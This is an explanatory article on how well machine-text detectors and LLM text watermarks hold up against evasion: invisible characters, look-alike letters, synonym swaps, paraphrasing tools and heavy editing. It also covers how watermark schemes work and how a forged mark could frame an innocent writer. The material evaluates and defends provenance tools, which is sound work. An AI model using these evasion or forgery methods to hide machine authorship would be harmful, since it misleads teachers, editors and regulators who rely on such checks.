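To clean texts before scoring, Shill and Nandi deleted invisible characters, replaced look-alike letters using a table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC, a standard Unicode conversion. After cleaning, log probability flagged 1% of the human texts that had contained invisible characters, down from 98%. Detection of machine texts with look-alike letters returned to between 86% and 104% of its original level.

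The look-alike table is essential because NFKC does not convert letters from one alphabet to another. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) found that NFKC alone did nothing against look-alike letters. Their RoBERTa classifier missed 41% of machine texts containing these letters, and a table of replacements cut this to 2%.

A longer table is not necessarily better. Unicode's full list of confusable characters changed 15% of the unaltered RAID documents in Shill and Nandi's study, compared with 3% for the short table, and raised false positives for four of the nine detectors. Formatting can also affect the verdict. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, a study of Russian texts, Kirichenko (2026) removed emphasis markers without changing the wording. This changed which lines the program treated as headings, and a confident verdict of "machine" became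 "human".

*NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) tested cleaning at a much stricter cut-off, set to flag 0.1% of human texts. Binoculars caught 75.5% of unedited machine texts, but only 4.2% of those with look-alike letters and 2.0% of those with invisible characters. Cleaning raised these last two rates to 56.3% and 62.0% without adding any false flags among 7,521 human texts. Each type of edit covered only about 50 machine texts, so the percentages are approximate.

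Cleaning can't restore words that an attacker has replaced. After cleaning, Binoculars detected 50.5% of machine texts across all the edits, but only 14.5% of those with synonym swaps. Cui and colleagues then added a small classifier trained separately for each kind of text, such as news or recipes, which raised overall detection to 55.5%. Synonym swaps also survived cleaning in Shill and Nandi's tests, where they cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30% at a 1% false-positive rate.

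### Paraphrasing since 2024

Dipper, the passage rewriter that Wang and colleagues used, had a less straightforward effect in Shill and Nandi's later RAID tests. It raised the AUC of five of the nine detectors but lowered the detection rate of all nine. Binoculars' AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, while its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 74% to 68%.

Paraphrasing machine texts with Dipper can raise the AUC while reducing how many are caught at a strict cut-off, because it makes their scores more alike. Machine texts that had looked human move up past many human texts, which raises the AUC. Some of the most obvious machine texts move down past the cut-off, so a school using it would catch less machine writing. When Shill and Nandi paraphrased the human texts as well, Binoculars' AUC was 0.81, lower than without any paraphrasing.

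There is less evidence for the stronger claim that rewriting makes machine text easier to catch. Creanga and Dinu base it on three rounds of rewriting by a language model told to sound more human. The rewritten texts used more varied verbs, which moved them further from human writing on that measure, but the share of texts their classifier caught fell slightly, from 100% before rewriting to 95% afterwards.

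The paraphraser's purpose probably matters more. Dipper is a general-purpose paraphraser, while commercial evasion tools aim to defeat detectors. The one Karr and colleagues tested did so almost completely. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) found that even the output of a paraphraser designed to imitate particular human styles became detectable again when a detector could judge many documents together.

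### Combining detectors

Wang and colleagues recommend combining metric-based and fine-tuned detectors because the two types tend to fail under different attacks, as the results for character-substituted generation and prompt rewording showed. They did not test any combination.

*Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky, 2025) combined Binoculars with a RoBERTa classifier and five simple measures, such as average word length. Before paraphrasing, the full combination had the best F1 score, 0.806, compared with 0.759 for RoBERTa alone. After a commercial tool paraphrased the machine texts, the full combination was still first at 0.672, but the five simple measures alone reached 0.668, a difference that means little with only 201 paraphrased texts.

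Used alone, Binoculars lost the most (0.196), and each combination that included it lost more than the one without it. Combining detectors improved ordinary performance but gave almost no advantage under this attack.

Combining detectors can also multiply false accusations. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, trained 23 detectors, one for each of 23 language models, and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Flagging an abstract whenever any of the 23 detectors flagged it caught nearly all machine rewrites, but also falsely flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the detectors' mistakes had been independent, that rate would have been about 21%. Setting one cut-off for the whole group lowered it to about 1%, and the median detection rate across the models was still 99.3%. However,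 the group missed one in six rewrites from the newest model, Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

### Commercial detectors and newer models

The 2024 stress test included no commercial detectors, which have since done well on ordinary text in independent tests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai with an open RoBERTa detector. Only Pangram kept false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. The open detector wrongly flagged up to 78% of human texts, according to a 2025 University of Chicago (BFI) brief of the same title.

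The research organisation Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial products on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. Each product missed at most 1% of passages that current models wrote from a simple prompt.

When models were given five passages by one author and told to imitate the author's style, detectors' miss rates rose to between 10% and 18%. For scientific writing, the rates were between 24% and 29%. In the 2024 stress test, including examples in the prompt had barely reduced detectors' accuracy.

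Nakajima and Mizuno gave Pangram a harder test. They had each of 23 models reduce human-written scientific abstracts to key points and write them up again. Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. If these rates carried over to the school with 100 machine-written essays among 1,000, nearly every flag would be right, but Pangram would catch between about 20 and 94 of the 100, depending on the model used. Epoch AI had tested the same version of Pangram, 3.3.2, on simple prompts and found no misses. The miss rate can therefore depend heavily on the task and the generator, even when no one is trying to evade detection.

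Results from Nakajima and Mizuno's own classifiers also cast doubt on one of Wang and colleagues' explanations, that OpenAI's detector was fragile because its training data was outdated. A classifier trained on GPT-4's rewrites caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and later OpenAI models. But newer training data did not help with older text, since classifiers trained on the three newest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Detection carried over best between models with similar vocabularies, regardless of their age.

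Results for a commercial product can also become outdated quickly. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on September 30, 2026, shortly after Nakajima and Mizuno finished testing it.

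## How the watermark held up, and what that means for provenance tools

The detectors discussed so far infer a text's origin from how it reads, so a new model can make them outdated. The watermark in the stress test, from *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, is instead a pattern that the generator adds on purpose and anyone with the key can test for.

### How the scheme works

The generator takes three extra steps before it picks each token:

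1. It uses the key and the preceding token to produce a series of pseudo-random numbers, which anyone with the key can reproduce.
2. With these numbers it marks a share γ of the vocabulary green and the rest red.
3. It adds a fixed bonus δ to the score of every green token, then converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

The bonus multiplies the weight of each green token by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's chance rises from 50% to 88%. The bonus hardly matters when one word is almost certain. If a model gives "Obama" a probability of 99.9% after "Barack", the alternatives together stay below 1% even when they are all green and "Obama" is red.

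Wang and colleagues used a variant called "selfhash", in which a token's colour depends on several preceding tokens and on the token itself. In either version, the detector needs the key but not the language model. It works out the colour of every token again and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where G is the number of green tokens among T. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the usual size of chance fluctuations. By the scheme's own calculation, z exceeds 4 in only about 3 of 100,000 texts written without the key.

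Repetition can break that calculation. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name 30 times has 30 green tokens from a single coincidence. Counting each pair only once fixes this.

Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.25 and the threshold to 4. In a text of 110 tokens, chance alone gives 27.5 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The text therefore needs 46 green tokens to pass the threshold.

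To be detected reliably, a watermarked text also needs enough places where the model could have chosen different words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* reports that 98.4% of 200-token texts passed the detection threshold with γ at 0.5 and δ at 2. The texts that failed were mainly predictable passages, often ones where the model had reproduced a memorised human text. The detector missed none of the three quarters of texts with the most freedom of word choice.

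### What editing does to the pattern

A watermarked text of 110 tokens, 66 of them green, has a z of about 8.5. If someone replaces half of the tokens at random without knowing the key, about 33 of the original green tokens remain, and a quarter of the 55 new tokens, about 14, are green by chance. The total is then about 47, and z falls to 4.2, just above the threshold.

This calculation ignores the effect on neighbouring tokens. When a token's colour depends on the one before it, changing one token also re-randomises the colour of the next. If a random half of the tokens change, only about a quarter of all tokens are unchanged and still follow an unchanged token. The expected z is then 2.1, well below the threshold. Replacing one continuous half of the text weakens the watermark much less, because nearly every token in the other half keeps its predecessor.

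The same team's follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), describes versions of the watermark in which the colours depend on several preceding tokens. A wider window reduces the problem of repeated phrases, but each edit affects the colours of more surrounding tokens.

Longer texts make the watermark easier to detect, because z grows with the square root of the number of tokens if the share of green tokens stays the same. If heavy rewriting leaves 30% of a text's tokens green, compared with the 25% expected by chance, z is only 1.2 at 110 tokens but reaches 4 at 1,200. The follow-up study found the same pattern in practice. After people thoroughly paraphrased watermarked text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the mark at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

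### Results in the stress test

On the leaderboard, the watermark lost less than 3% of its AUC in every group of attacks listed for it. A reworded prompt, which the leaderboard omits, left its relative AUC at 99.98. The watermark also had little effect on measured text quality. Perplexity rose from 1.93 to 2.12, and MAUVE, which measures similarity to human texts, rose from 0.944 to 0.964.

Only passage rewriting did serious damage. At its strongest, it cut the AUC to 75.79, which the paraphrasing average of 97.17 largely hides.

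A detector can have a high AUC but a low detection rate at a strict threshold, as DeBERTa's results showed. The table below assumes that z averages 0 for human texts and has a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of text. The first three rows continue the 110-token example, and the last starts from the AUC that Wang and colleagues measured after heavy rewriting.

| Watermarked texts | Average z | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at z > 4 |
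|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 8.5 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Half replaced, neighbours unaffected | 4.2 | 0.999 | 97% | 59% |
| Half replaced, neighbours disturbed | 2.1 | 0.93 | 42% | 3% |
| Heavy passage rewriting | 1.0 | 0.76 | 9% | 0.1% |

In the third row, a watermarked text scores higher than a human one 93% of the time, but the threshold that Wang and colleagues set would miss 97% of the watermarked texts. The watermark's rank on their leaderboard is a poor guide to how many attacked texts that threshold would catch.

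The test's texts were only 110 tokens long, which left little room for the watermark. But the high temperature that Wang and colleagues used for GPT-J probably helped it, by giving the generator more open choices, and so more places for the mark, than a current model would have at ordinary settings.

"Stumbling Blocks" has no watermark results for the two prompting attacks it ran only on GPT-4, because outsiders cannot add a watermark to a closed model. It also did not test forgery. Someone who worked out which words the watermark counts as green could write a text that tests positive without using the model, and could use it to discredit an innocent writer.

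The scheme also depends on whoever runs the generator to add the watermark, and anyone who runs an open model can leave it out. The leaderboard therefore compares detectors that can examine any text with one that works only on text marked in advance.

Wang and colleagues suggest watermarking a text's meaning instead of its words to defend against paraphrasing. They point to a scheme by Hou and others (2023), four of whom also worked on the stress test. In this scheme, the generator keeps generating versions of each sentence until the meaning of one falls into a region that the key permits. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning should usually stay in the same region, even if every word changes. The stress test does not include this scheme.

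### Watermarks in use

Google was the first to use a text watermark at scale. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes Google's October 2024 statement that SynthID-Text was running in the Gemini chatbots and serving millions of users. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google also released the code for open models.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would carry a version of the same watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) places it in a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. These methods replace the random draw that picks each word with one that the key determines, rather than favouring a green list.

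Aaronson's version shows how this can leave a trace without changing the probabilities. Suppose the next word is "overcast" with probability 0.6 or "grey" with probability 0.4. The key and the preceding words assign each candidate a number r between 0 and 1, and the generator picks the candidate with the highest value of

r^(1/p),

where p is the word's probability. If r is 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey", the values are about 0.31 and 0.41, and the generator writes "grey". Over many contexts, "overcast" still comes up 60% of the time. But the chosen words tend to have high values of r, whereas the words in a human text average about 0.5. When only one word is possible, the generator picks it whatever its r, so the choice leaves no trace.

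Google DeepMind compared watermarked and ordinary answers on part of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic found no effect on content, creativity or readability in its own tests.

OpenAI followed on October 5, 2026, with a watermarking method called textGrain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company's published test results support this. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. Rates were substantially lower for mathematics, because mathematical writing leaves less choice of words.

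The 17% in Rijo's headline doesn't contradict the stress test's relative AUC of 99.86 under editing, because the two figures measure different things. On the assumptions of the table above, a detection rate of 17% at 1% false positives corresponds to an AUC of about 0.83. Most of the stress test's editing attacks also changed just a few characters, whereas the 17% is for text with a quarter of its words changed.

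On December 2, 2026, the French AI company Mistral published a watermark built on Aaronson's selection rule. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a much stricter setting than OpenAI's. But each company tested its own method on its own texts, so the figures do not show which watermark is better.

### What a result can prove

A test for Claude's watermark can show that Claude was probably involved at some point, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, suggests that the strength of the mark may indicate how much Claude contributed. But strength also depends on length, subject and later editing, so a weak mark could come from a human essay that Claude lightly edited or from a Claude essay that was heavily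 edited afterward.

Translation clearly shows the difference between involvement and authorship. If a student writes an essay in Polish and Claude translates it into English, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries a full watermark. Proofreading changes few words, so it may leave no detectable watermark.

A missing mark proves even less about where a text came from. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists reasons Claude's own text may test negative, including short passages, heavy editing, paraphrasing and mixing with other writing. Six older Claude models may also fail to mark their text reliably when a developer changes the sampling settings. Text from another company's model carries a different mark or none, so Claude's detector will not pick it up.

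Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by ChatGPT with the watermark on, and the detector performs as it did on 200-token psychology passages. It catches 80 of the machine-written essays and wrongly flags nine of the 900 human ones, so about 90% of its flags are right. If the students change a quarter of the words in the machine-written essays, the detector catches only 17 of them, and about 65% of its flags are right.

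Checking every essay with several companies' detectors would produce more false flags, as happened with Nakajima and Mizuno's 23 classifiers. Few schools can run such checks for now. OpenAI gives access to approved researchers and expert organisations, and has kept its detector off the public web because it may miss marks or give false positives. Anthropic is running a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations.

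Restricted access makes it harder for an attacker to edit a text until it passes, but also makes results harder to challenge. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a law firm's briefing, notes that no one outside the company that holds the key can confirm a result. A student accused on the basis of a watermark would have to trust the company that ran the test.

### The European marking rules

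Anthropic and OpenAI introduced text watermarks in response to the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The article exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input.

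The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. Systems launched before that date had a transition period until December 2, 2026, according to Timewell (2026). The Act sets no minimum detection rate, so it leaves open whether a mark detected only 17% of the time after moderate editing counts as robust.

Companies can use the voluntary June 2026 Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content to show how they will comply. About 190 organisations have signed it, according to Anthropic. The EU combines several methods rather than relying on a single permanent watermark, according to an article on Adobe Experience League. These methods are watermarks, metadata, cryptographic signatures, logging and fingerprints, which identify content by comparing it with stored records.

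Companies have applied the rules differently. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI is adding marks to ChatGPT and Codex text only in the EU, though developers elsewhere can switch them on for their own products. The lack of a ChatGPT mark in an essay is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote it in either France or Canada, and it is weaker in Canada.

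### Choosing a tool

Signed metadata is a record of who made or processed a file, attached to the file with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. Anthropic and OpenAI use an open standard called C2PA for images. Anyone can check Claude's signatures with a free tool, and a valid signature is much stronger evidence than a statistical score. But copying text out of a document leaves the record behind, and OpenAI warns that uploads, screenshots and format changes can also remove it.

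Wang and colleagues mention output logs, which record what a generator produced, as a defence against paraphrasing. They draw on work by Krishna and others (2023), who searched a database of past outputs for passages close in meaning to the text in question. Such a search can find a match even after the wording has changed. But keeping a log requires the operator to store users' texts, which creates privacy risks that a watermark avoids.

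| Tool | Who must cooperate | After someone copies the text | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The generator's operator and the key holder | Survives, but weakens with editing | One provider's model was probably involved |
| Signed metadata | Whoever creates the file | Lost | Who signed the file and what they recorded |
| Output log | The generator's operator | Can still match | The system produced a similar text |
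| Detector | No one | Still works | The text resembles machine writing |

An organisation that controls the generator has the most options. For example, a newspaper that uses AI to draft sports reports can log every draft, sign the published files and switch on a watermark if its provider offers one. It could then settle most internal questions by checking the log, and use the watermark to help identify copies circulating elsewhere.

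A teacher or editor who receives a text from a stranger can rarely use logs or metadata. A watermark test is worth running if the likely provider offers one, but a negative result should count only slightly in the writer's favour. If the generator is unknown or adds no watermark, the only option left is a detector, which has the weaknesses that the stress test found.

The strictness of the threshold and what happens after a flag should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A website that filters spam can accept a false-positive rate of 1% if a moderator restores wrongly blocked posts. At the same rate, a university that checks 100,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about 1,000. A watermark threshold of z > 4 would wrongly flag about three, if the scheme's calculation holds, but it would miss more of the machine-generated texts that had been edited. Even a correct flag would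 show only that a model had been involved, so a misconduct case would still need evidence of how the student used it, such as drafts or the document's editing history.
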